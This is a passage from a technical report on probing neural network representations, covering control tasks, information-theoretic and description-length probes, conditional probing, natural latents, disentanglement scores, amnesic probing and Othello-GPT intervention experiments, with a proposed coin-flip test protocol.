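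Many researchers use linear probes, partly because a network's next layer usually starts by taking weighted sums of the activations. A linear probe can therefore read roughly what a single downstream unit can. But the next layer has many units and a nonlinearity, and more layers may follow, so the network may be able to use information that a linear probe can't read. Pimentel and Cotterell write that restricting the analysis to linearly encoded information "seems arbitrary".

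A linear probe's accuracy can also depend on how the researcher labels the variable. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-examines published probes of Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. A linear probe that labelled each square black, white or empty had an accuracy of 0.74, while one that used "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player whose turn it is, reached 0.99. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two sets of labels.

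### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect probes that are too strong. They studied ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers on top of ordinary word vectors, and probed its first recurrent layer for parts of speech. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn in proportion to how often the real tags occur, and the word keeps that tag in every sentence. Since the random tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random tags.

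| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weights limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real tags and more than 20 points better at memorising random ones, so its advantage on the real tags may come from the probe's capacity. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units reduced accuracy very little, while dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help. On a harder task, predicting which word each word in a sentence depends on, the more selective probe was clearly less accurate. A bilinear probe (the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words) had an accuracy of 89.0% and a selectivity of 6.6, against 92.3%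 and −0.7 for a probe with a hidden layer. Hewitt and Liang accept that a nonlinear probe may sometimes be the better choice.

A control task tests only for the shortcut it was designed to reproduce. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by inferring the position. To control for this, the researchers trained separate probes on the real labels shuffled among the states at each position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control probes' by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

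### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can find. If the aim is to estimate I(T;Z), a classifier's score is a lower bound (see the section on neural estimators), and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound, however complicated it is. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it.

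They also prove that if BERT gives every word in every sentence its own vector, and is therefore injective, its vectors for a sentence have exactly as much mutual information with any linguistic property as the sentence itself. We would then learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT.

"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" compares BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. Each estimate came from the best of 50 trained probes. In English, parts of speech have an entropy of 3.61 bits. BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and fastText left 0.39, a gain of 0.16 bits. BERT had a positive gain in only five of the eleven languages. In Basque its gain was −0.06 bits. The true gain cannot be negative, because BERT's vector for a word determines which word it is, and the word determines its fastText vector. The probes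 therefore missed some of the information, so even these estimates measured how easy the information was to extract.

Pimentel and colleagues also criticise control tasks. They argue that the best solution to one is a lookup table with a default tag for unknown words, so choosing probes for selectivity favours those that memorise badly, even though learning a language takes a lot of memorising. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that uses prompting in place of an ordinary classifier scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. Its selectivity would make it the worst of the probes tested, but the paper's other experiments suggest it is the best. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random tags.

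The argument for the strongest probe is valid if mutual information is the goal. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) reject that goal in *Conditional probing*. A representation that assigns each sentence its own arbitrary whole number has the same mutual information with every property as BERT's does, but it would be less useful. Hewitt and colleagues treat the family V as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the variable. Pimentel and colleagues come close to this position, since they recommend that future work define "ease of extraction" and say they know of hardly any attempts to do so.

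The strongest probe is unsuitable for the recovery test because, on an injective layer, it returns I(X;Z), which is a property of the environment. However, a low score from a simple probe proves very little about what the activations contain.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that most probes still learn from the correct answers, so the old worry remains that the probe, rather than the network, learned the task. They instead train the network further with random rewards, which contain no information about correctness, and measure how much it improves. The rewards can't teach it the answers, but this method changes the network, so it measures what the network could do with a little more training rather than what a frozen layer represents.

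### Charging for data

A third approach lets the probe be flexible but counts how many examples it needs. Let L(n) be a probe's average log-loss on new cases after it has learned from n examples. Several proposed measures summarize this curve in different ways.

In the coin-flip environment, one layer might copy the eleven flips while another outputs only their majority. The two are easy to compare using a simple probe that counts how often each activation vector has appeared with each label. If a vector has appeared k times, always with the same label, the probe gives that label a probability of (k + 1)/(k + 2). For a vector it has never seen, it gives each label 50%. With unlimited data, this probe gets the full bit about the majority from both layers.

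Pimentel and Cotterell's Bayesian mutual information, mentioned in the last section, is the difference between an agent's average log-losses H_θ without and with the activations, after it has learned from a set d_N of N labelled examples:

I_θ(T→Z | d_N) = H_θ(Z | d_N) − H_θ(Z | T, d_N).

After 1,000 examples, the tally reader gets 0.18 bits about the majority from the copying layer and 0.997 from the majority layer. Pimentel and Cotterell plot this quantity against N. In English, they extracted information about parts of speech much more slowly from random word vectors than from fastText vectors, but with enough data the two amounts nearly converged. A researcher who probes only with a large dataset could conclude that random vectors are almost as good as trained ones.

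Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the length of a message instead. Two people both have the activations, but only one has the labels, and she must send them in as few bits as possible. In the online version, she works in blocks:

1. She sends the first t₁ labels with a uniform code, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels.
2. Both people train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
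3. She uses the probe's predictions to encode the next, larger block, and they repeat the second step.

The total is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K + Σᵢ log₂ 1/pᵢ(block i + 1),

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on everything up to block i gives to the next block of labels. With blocks of one label, this is on average the sum of L(n) over the dataset. Their variational version sends the probe explicitly. Its length is KL(β‖α) plus the expected log-loss in bits, where α is a distribution over the probe's weights that both people agreed on beforehand and β is the distribution after training. A probe that needs precise, unusual weights therefore costs more.

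Voita and Titov applied variational and online codes to ELMo, using the large nonlinear probe that Hewitt and Liang had found unselective. A uniform code for the roughly 950,000 training labels would take over 5,000 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags (%) | Online code, real / random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First recurrent layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
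| Second recurrent layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

In the first recurrent layer, the probe's accuracies on real and random tags differ by less than six percentage points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits. In the word vectors, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the real tags still take fewer bits.

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, point out that such a measure describes a dataset of one particular size. They fix a target loss ε instead and propose two measures:

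- ε sample complexity = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε
- surplus description length = Σₙ max(L(n) − ε, 0)

The first measure is the number of examples the probe needs to reach the target, and the second is the total excess loss it accumulates before reaching it. The table gives all of these measures for the tally reader and the majority.

| | Copying layer | Majority layer |
|---|---|---|
| V-information | 1 bit | 1 bit |
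| Bayesian mutual information after 1,000 examples | 0.18 bits | 0.997 bits |
| Length of the code for 1,000 labels | 908 bits | 18 bits |
| Sample complexity at ε = 0.1 bits | about 28,000 | 27 |
| Surplus description length at ε = 0.1 bits | about 5,000 bits | 5 bits |

Measures that account for the amount of data needed can therefore distinguish two layers with equal V-information, but they still depend on the reader. A tally can't exploit patterns across strings, so on the copying layer it would give exactly the same figures for the parity as for the majority. A logistic reader would learn the majority from a copy with far fewer examples but would never learn the parity, so its sample complexity for the parity is infinite. Hewitt and colleagues (2021) likewise note that description length still requires choosing a family of probes. However, Voita and Titov report that the codelength stayed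 stable across ten probe settings while accuracy did not.

Pimentel and Cotterell object that description length grows without limit as the dataset grows. For the tally reader on the copying layer, a million labels take about 18,300 bits. Surplus description length has the same problem if ε is set to the true conditional entropy, which a learner with continuous parameters approaches but never reaches. Bayesian mutual information converges to the V-information, which is finite but no longer distinguishes the two layers. A researcher should therefore report the whole curve over dataset size, or at least several points on it.

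### Raw inputs, untrained networks and conditional probing

A probe score also needs a baseline. Probing the raw input shows how well the probe predicts the variable without the network, and probing an untrained network shows what the architecture contributes.

Hewitt and Liang made the second comparison with an untrained recurrent network that ran on ELMo's word vectors. A linear probe predicted parts of speech from it with an accuracy of 96.3%, against 96.6% for ELMo's second trained layer. On accuracy alone, training that layer seems to have achieved almost nothing. But selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer, so the probe of the untrained network probably relied more on recognising individual words. They also cite Zhang and Bowman, who found that trained models clearly beat untrained ones once the probe had less training data. This finding fits the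 loss curves above, where a good representation helps most at small sample sizes.

Subtracting a baseline's score can hide what a layer contributes when the probe gets different information from the two. Suppose the target is a pair, the majority and the parity of the eleven flips, and the probe predicts each with its own logistic regression. The probe gets 1 bit from the raw flips, all about the majority, and about 1.04 bits from a layer that outputs only the parity. The difference is nearly zero, although the layer gives the probe the parity, which it can't get from the raw flips.

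Hewitt and colleagues (2021) solve this with conditional probing. They train one probe on the baseline B and the activations together, and another on B with zeros in place of the activations. The difference in their losses estimates the conditional V-information,

I_V(T→Z | B) = H_V(Z | B) − H_V(Z | B, T).

*Conditional probing: measuring usable information beyond a baseline* compares two ways of measuring what a layer adds to a baseline. Ordinary subtraction probes the layer and the baseline separately and takes the difference, while conditional probing measures how much a probe improves when it is given the layer as well as the baseline. With ELMo's word vectors as the baseline and coarse part-of-speech tags as the target, subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first recurrent layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent decline came from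 the second layer losing information that the word vectors already supplied. In RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve layers, the part-of-speech information missing from the word vectors also persisted into deeper layers than subtraction suggested. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning did not change the trend across layers.

### Floors and ceilings

Garg combines a baseline with an upper limit. The floor is the share of the variable's variance that a declared set of simple inputs can predict, and the ceiling is the share that the full input can predict. If R² is the probe's score, the normalised score is

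U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The denominator is the range in which a probe can show that the network computed something beyond the simple inputs. It is close to zero if the simple inputs already predict the variable well, or if even the full input barely predicts it.

Garg tested this on transformers that pool the results of simulated studies. Each study reports an estimate and its sampling variance, and the network has to infer how much the true effects vary between studies to weight the estimates correctly. The probe's target was the logarithm of the total weight. When Garg moved the networks to data where sampling noise dominated, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, mostly because the target was less predictable from the data. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09, so the normalised score went from 0.78 to 0.82.

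Garg also computed floors for well-known probes of language models, using simple text features such as short runs of letters or words:

- For the coordinates of places around the world, letter patterns in the names reached an R² of 0.61, and the published probes recovered 63–77% of the remaining headroom. For places in New York City the floor was 0.33, and two published probes scored 0.22 and 0.36, so they say little about whether the models have a map of the city.
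- For whether a statement is true, the floor was 0.97–0.99 on two datasets of number comparisons. When Garg trained on those and tested on Spanish–English translations, the floor fell to chance, while the published probes reached 0.97.
- For a user's age, gender, education and economic status, the floor was 0.92–0.98 and the published probes scored 0.94–0.98. The role-played conversations had been written to reveal these attributes.

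Garg could not estimate the ceilings for the language-model scores and set them to 1 instead, so those scores are approximate. Using different simple inputs would also change every floor. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher.

### Two tests with exactly known targets

Sometimes a researcher can compute the posterior, the probability distribution that an ideal observer would assign to a task's answer, and check whether a network represents it. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, did this for three tasks in which earlier work had suggested that networks learn to represent probabilities. In the first, two groups of 50 simulated neurons respond to the same stimulus with varying strength, and the network estimates the stimulus. In the second, each group responds to its own stimulus and the network estimates the sum. In the third, the network tracks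 a drifting quantity through 40 noisy measurements.

They trained networks to minimise squared error, with 200 hidden units for the first two tasks and a recurrent layer of 13 for the third, and then fitted three probes to the hidden activations:

- a nonlinear probe with 512 hidden units that predicted the whole posterior
- a linear probe that predicted the same posterior
- a nonlinear probe that tried to reconstruct the network's input

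The researchers used two artificial networks as reference points. A "copycat" network passed its input straight to the hidden layer (in the tracking task, only the most recent measurements), while a probabilistic network held the logarithm of the posterior by construction. The nonlinear posterior probe did well on both, and the researchers call it the readout fallacy to take such a result as evidence that a network represents the posterior. The input probe distinguished the two networks because it could reconstruct the input only from the copycat. In the second task, the linear probe also distinguished them because it read the posterior less accurately from the copycat.

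In the first two tasks, the posterior was easy to decode from the trained networks, but the input was also easy to decode, about as easy as it was from the copycat. In the tracking task, the networks discarded some of the older measurements, though less than an ideal filter would. The posterior was considerably harder to decode from them than from either reference network, and it became harder during training, even though the networks tracked the quantity accurately. Shrinking the recurrent layer to five units did not help.

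Discarding the input is a stricter condition than recovery, since a network could compute the posterior in usable form and still keep a copy of the input. Kalburge and Lengyel therefore use a weaker criterion, that a linear probe should be able to read the posterior. In the second task, the trained network's code was more linear than the copycat's. But the gap between the linear and nonlinear probes did not differ significantly from the gap in untrained networks, so the linearity cannot be attributed to training. An earlier conference version, *Probabilistic representations fail to emerge in task-optimized neural networks* (2025), varied the variance of the initial weights by a factor of 100 and found no setting in which the networks compressed their input adequately.

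Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) reached a more positive result in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained small transformers to predict the next token in sequences from hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state determines the odds of each token. For one process with three hidden states, an ideal observer's beliefs about the state form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. A linear regression from the activations to these beliefs reproduced the pattern, which became clearer during training. In another process, the activations distinguished beliefs that imply the same next-token prediction, so the probe was not just recovering the network's output.

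An untrained transformer's activations would already have the maximum mutual information with the belief, because the tokens determine the belief. The evidence for recovery therefore comes from using a linear probe and from the change during training. This makes the evidence stronger than the T-Maze result, for which Lambrechts and colleagues used a nonlinear critic. The transformer result would still fail Kalburge and Lengyel's stricter criterion if the tokens themselves remained readable from the activations, and the linear regression alone does not rule that out.

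### A protocol for the majority and the parity

The coin-flip environment needs one change before it can test recovery of the majority, because a logistic reader already gets the full bit from the raw flips, leaving no room for improvement. Suppose the environment emits the first flip unchanged, then emits a 1 for each later flip that differs from the one before it and a 0 for each that doesn't. The eleven emitted bits still determine all the flips. But turning over all eleven coins reverses the majority and leaves every difference bit unchanged, so those bits are individually useless to a logistic reader. Only the first bit helps, giving the reader about 0.04 bits about the majority and nothing about the parity. Both variables now have a floor near 0 and a ceiling of 1 bit.

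The test itself could go as follows:

1. Choose the readers before looking at any scores. A logistic regression and a probe with one hidden layer of ten units would be reasonable, and the researcher should report both.
2. Split the data by string, with 1,536 strings for training the probe and the other 512 for testing, and balance both variables in each part. If the researcher splits 10,000 random samples instead, nearly every test string will also occur in training, and a probe that memorises labels will pass. The training set must also be large compared with the probe. A logistic reader of 300 units can generally fit any labels at all on 301 strings.
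3. Run both readers on the emitted bits, on the trained layer, and on the same layer in many untrained networks, and record the log-loss on the test strings each time.
4. Repeat with shuffled labels. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), which includes a parity task, control probes trained on shuffled labels had average accuracies between 0.498 and 0.502, while the real probes reached at least 0.9997.
5. Repeat with 96, 192, 384 and 768 training strings, and compare how many strings the probe needs on the trained layer and on the untrained ones.
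6. If the trained layer scores lower than the emitted bits on some variable, add the emitted bits to the probe's input and compute the conditional score.

The table gives the V-information for a logistic reader of several possible layers, which the scores should approach if the probe generalises well.

| What the layer holds | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| The emitted bits, unchanged | 0.04 bits | 0 bits |
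| The original flips, restored | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The number of ones, in threshold units | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Only the majority | 1 bit | 0.04 bits |

The exact mutual information with the majority is 1 bit in every row. The second row shows a limit of the protocol, since a layer that restores the flips makes every weighted vote readable, including the majority. The next section covers whether a layer isolates the variable.

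The strength of the test depends on the number of untrained networks. Suppose a pass means at least 0.5 bits about the majority on the test strings, and none of 20 untrained networks passes. With 95% confidence, their true pass rate is then below about 14%. Suppose also that a researcher initially put the chance of recovery at 30% and assumes that every network with recovery passes. If the trained network passes, the researcher should raise that estimate to at least 75%. With 60 untrained networks and no passes, the limit on the pass rate falls to about 5%, and the minimum estimate rises to about 90%.

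That calculation relies on untrained networks being typical of all networks without recovery, and they may not be. Training on almost any task could make the flips, and therefore the majority, easier to read. The researcher should therefore also train some networks of the same design on a task that doesn't require the majority, such as reporting whether the first and last flips agree, and count how many pass.

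## Whether the variable is isolated and used

A high probe score does not show whether any part of a layer carries the macrovariable and little else, or whether the rest of the network uses it. A network can pass every check in the last section without isolating the macrovariable or using it.

### Variables that two learners must share

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that learners arrive at the same summaries, which is more than having activations that determine those summaries. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which two summaries must match. They consider two learners who make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different internal variables, called latents. Split the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ may satisfy two conditions:

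- **Mediation.** Once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Λ accounts for everything that the parts have in common.
- **Redundancy.** Either part alone determines Λ. In the approximate version, H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂) are both at most some small ε.

A natural latent satisfies both. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You can estimate the temperature precisely from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and the details of distant chunks are roughly independent given the temperature.

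Their main theorem is that any mediating variable M determines any redundant variable R. In the exact case with two parts, X₁ and X₂, redundancy means that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Both equal R, so R is independent of itself given M, which is possible only if R is constant once M is known. Therefore H(R|M) = 0.

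If Λ and Λ′ are both natural latents, the theorem applies in both directions, and each determines the other. When the conditions hold only approximately, each leaves a little uncertainty about the other. Wentworth and Lorell work through a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times and records whether most flips were heads, then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch's majority is nearly redundant, because the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. By the theorem, the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority. Knowing the majority, however, reveals little about the exact bias.

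The mutual information test checks only one of these two directions. X₁ is a mediator, because the parts are independent once X₁ is known. So a layer that copies X₁ determines every natural latent of the environment, as the theorem requires, without summarising anything. The match holds in both directions only if the network's own variable is also a natural latent, and the theorem does not guarantee that a network has one. Wentworth and Lorell expect that systems which predict some observations from others through a narrow channel will often represent natural latents, but they offer this as intuition.

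The majority of eleven independent flips is not a natural latent, because no small part of the string determines it. A designer could fix this by choosing Z with a coin flip and then independently drawing two strings of eleven flips whose majority is Z. Each string determines Z, and the strings are independent given Z. A network that has to predict one string from the other then needs only Z, which is 1 bit of the 11 in its input. This environment would be a fairer test of convergence than the original.

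### A two-sided test

The theorem suggests a stricter test of recovery, which is to look for a component T′ of the activations, such as a unit or a group of units, for which H(Z|T′) and H(T′|Z) are both small. H(Z|T′) is the uncertainty about the macrovariable Z that remains once T′ is known. H(T′|Z) is the information in T′ besides Z, and it equals H(T′) − I(T′;Z). The table gives both quantities for the majority of a single string of eleven flips.

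| Component T′ | H(Z\|T′), in bits | H(T′\|Z), in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One flip | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| The first ten flips | 0.25 | 9.25 |
| All eleven flips | 0 | 10 |
| One random tanh unit | 0 | 10 |
| The number of ones | 0 | 1.8 |
| A unit that outputs only the majority | 0 | 0 |

A copy of the input fails this test at every group size. Small groups of flips leave too much uncertainty about the majority, and large groups contain too much other information. The untrained tanh unit, which passes the original test, fails this one by 10 bits.

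The researcher has to decide in advance what counts as a component. If any function of the activations qualifies, then "the majority of the copied flips" is a component of the copying layer, and the layer passes the test. Limiting components to units, small groups or linear projections avoids this, but it is the same kind of choice as picking a family of probes.

The test result also depends on how mutual information is estimated. Consider a unit that outputs tanh(2(n − 5.5)), where n is the number of ones. Its exact output determines n, so H(T′|Z) is 1.8 bits. With 30 bins between −1 and 1, H(T′|Z) falls to 0.99 bits, because only n = 5 and n = 6 land outside the end bins. With two bins it is 0, and the unit passes the test. For continuous inputs the exact value is usually infinite, so the result depends entirely on the chosen scale. A plug-in estimate is also biased in the network's favour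 because it underestimates entropy. With 64 recorded strings, 32 for each majority, the estimate of H(T′|Z) for a copy of the input cannot exceed 5 bits, half the true value.

### The mutual information gap

*Natural Abstractions* points out that research on disentangled representations shares tools and motivations with Wentworth's programme. This research tries to train networks whose internal variables each correspond to one factor behind the data, such as an object's size or position. It mostly uses variational autoencoders, which compress each input into a few noisy numbers, called latents, and reconstruct the input from them.

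Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed a score for this called the mutual information gap. For each of K known factors v_k, find the latent z_a with the most information about it and the latent z_b with the second most. The score is

MIG = (1/K) Σ [I(z_a;v_k) − I(z_b;v_k)] / H(v_k).

The mutual information gap runs from 0 to 1. For each factor, Chen and colleagues take the highest mutual information between any latent and that factor, then subtract the second-highest. The subtraction guards against latents that mix the factors, so that each has some information about several of them, and against several latents duplicating the same factor.

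| Latents | Gap for A | Gap for B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A + B and A − B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, A and B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A + 2B and a constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The score fails in the last row. A + 2B takes a different value for each combination of A and B, so a single latent encodes both variables without isolating either, yet the gap is large because there is no runner-up. *FAVAE* (2019) reports that when a single latent was enough to reconstruct simple data, strong regularisation pushed all the factors into it and the gap became large, so the researchers excluded such cases. The two-sided test would catch them, because A + 2B contains a full bit of information that is not about A.

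In the second row, the gap is 0 even though a linear probe can read A perfectly from the sum and the difference, and so can the next layer. A score of 0 is right if the aim is one unit per factor. It is too strict as a test of recovery, since there is no general reason for a network's variables to line up with single units.

The mutual information gap would be almost useless if computed exactly on a deterministic layer. Every random tanh unit carries the full bit about the majority, so an untrained layer scores 0. A trained layer in which one unit encodes only the majority also scores 0 if any other unit still separates the strings. Chen and colleagues could avoid this because variational autoencoders add noise to their latents, but later work often drops the noise. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses each latent's mean and sorts 10,000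 points into 20 bins per latent. *Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation* (2023) uses 20 bins on one dataset and 50 on another. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) reports the gap with and without noise and finds it lower with noise. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the noise and the bins match.

### Properties that a network encodes but does not need

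Even a perfectly isolated variable may have no effect on what the network does. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties that cannot help with their task, which was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From a dataset of 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help to tell the three answers apart. They trained networks on these pairs and, for comparison, on equally many pairs from the full dataset, then probed the sentence vectors for tense. They repeated the procedure for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object.

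For one recurrent network, the probe's accuracy was:

| Property | Property could vary in training (%) | Property held constant in training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Guessing would give 50%. Much of the accuracy above that level came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. In a separate comparison on the full dataset, starting from random word vectors cut the accuracy for tense from 82.5% to 61.4%. That still beat guessing, and with random word vectors the accuracy was again about the same whether or not tense could vary.

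Ravichander and colleagues also built a task without language. Two strings of letters match if they begin with the same letter, a or b, and the researchers inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. A probe detected c well above chance, although c was irrelevant to the task. Networks with smaller hidden layers did the task equally well and encoded less about c. This fits the earlier finding that information about an input tends to survive when a layer is large enough to hold it. A positive probe result is therefore more meaningful when the layer is narrow.

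### Removing the variable

A more direct way to find out whether a network uses a property is to remove it and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the subspace that this classifier ignores.
3. Repeat with a new classifier until its accuracy is within one point of always guessing the most common label.
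4. Give the projected activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.

As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word prediction after removal (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels (grammatical relations) | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
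| Fine-grained parts of speech | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Phrase starts | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Phrase ends | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could read phrase boundaries well, but removing them did not hurt word prediction. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal (0.085, p = 0.871), though six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The result for parts of speech is convincing because removing random directions did much less harm. The result for dependency labels is unconvincing because removing them took 738 directions, nearly all that BERT has, and removing random directions did almost as much harm.

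These experiments also leave open whether BERT uses phrase boundaries. Elazar and colleagues suggest that it may use them in earlier layers. The 94% figure also comes from words that BERT could see. When they hid the words, as BERT's training does, accuracy was 57.7% before any removal. Removing phrase starts and ends lowered it to 56.9% and 56.2%, compared with 57.5% and 57.3% for random removal, so removing phrase boundaries may have a small effect.

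*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) describes two limits of removal. Linear methods protect only against linear probes, and a nonlinear probe can often recover the property afterwards. And if the property is statistically entangled with other content, no method can remove all of it and keep everything else. In the coin-flip example, the first classifier cannot predict the parity, so nothing is removed, although later layers could still compute it. For the majority, subtracting the flips' average from each flip stops a logistic reader from predicting it but, as an earlier section showed, removes almost none of the information. A network that does just as well after linear removal may therefore still use the variable in another form.

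### Same outputs, different representations

*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) proves how little a network's outputs reveal about its representation. Write a network as f = c∘h, where h turns the input into a representation and c, the head, turns the representation into an output. Many pairs (h, c) give the same f, and Sevetlidis calls the set of all such pairs a fiber. The criterion is that the outputs determine a property of the representation exactly when the property is the same for every pair in the fiber.

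Most interesting properties are not, and he shows this with a simple construction. Take any extra function q of the input, append it to the representation, and let the head ignore it:

h′(x) = (h(x), q(x)), c′(u, v) = c(u).

The new network gives the same output as the old one on every input, but a probe can now read q. On OfficeHome, a set of images in several styles, appending a style label raised a probe's accuracy at identifying the style from 0.667 to 1.000. On PACS, a similar dataset, it rose from 0.949 to 1.000. These results illustrate the theorem but add no evidence for it, since the construction guarantees them.

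The construction also shows that a variable can be isolated without being used. Suppose a network reports whether the first and last of the eleven flips agree, and someone adds a unit that outputs the majority but isn't connected to the head. That unit passes the two-sided test with 0 bits on each side, even though the network never uses it.

In ordinary training, nobody deliberately appends unused units, and Sevetlidis notes that architecture, regularisation and the optimiser all narrow down the representation a network learns. His second experiment suggests that they still allow quite different representations. He trained image classifiers with five methods to tell waterbirds from landbirds, choosing settings so that the methods performed similarly. Test accuracy ranged only from 87.7% to 89.0%, but a probe for the background, land or water, scored between 82.1% and 89.3%, and a measure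 of the number of directions the representation uses ranged from 1.8 to 35.7.

A researcher can avoid the criterion by restricting which networks to consider or by observing more than the outputs, for example by intervening on the activations. One such restriction is to one-to-one heads, for which a change to the input leaves the representation unchanged exactly when it leaves the output unchanged.

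### Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is the best-known case in which researchers planted a variable, decoded it and then intervened on it. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced this transformer to see what a language model learns from game transcripts alone. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. A square can therefore change colour many times after someone plays there, and there are far too many possible games to memorise. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) describes the network as having eight layers with 512 numbers each and a vocabulary of 60 moves. It trained on games of random legal moves, without being given the rules or shown a board, so it had to learn which moves are legal but had no reason to learn which are good.

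The macrovariable here is the state of the board. The moves determine it, so its mutual information with the activations would be maximal even if the weights were random. The researchers instead trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes were far more accurate on the trained network than on the same architecture with random weights.

The researchers then tested whether the network uses the board:

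1. Run a game through the network up to a middle layer.
2. Adjust the activations until the probe reads a slightly different board, for example one with a single disc changed to the other colour.
3. Let the remaining layers finish and look at which moves the network now predicts.

The predictions shifted towards the moves that are legal on the edited board. This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy after removal. Almost any damage to the activations can make predictions worse, but it is unlikely to shift them towards the legal moves of a specific different position.

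The edits show that later layers use what the probe reads. They do not show that any part of the network holds only the board, and the activations probably still determine the full list of moves, as they do in other transformers. This report counts a variable as recovered if it is in a form that later computation can use, so Othello-GPT recovers the board without passing the two-sided test.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2. They report up to 99% accuracy at matching the models' internal features to the board without supervision, and very similar board features across models. They regard this as considerably stronger evidence than the earlier studies. The results support convergence between architectures, but decoding accuracy and similarity don't show that the models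 use these features, so the editing experiment still matters.

The same kind of edit would work for the majority. We could run two strings with opposite majorities through the network and replace the component T′ in the first run with its value from the second. If the network was trained to report the majority and uses T′ to do so, its answer should flip. Swapping the appended unit that the head ignores would change nothing. Swapping a random component of the same size would be the control, as random directions were for BERT.
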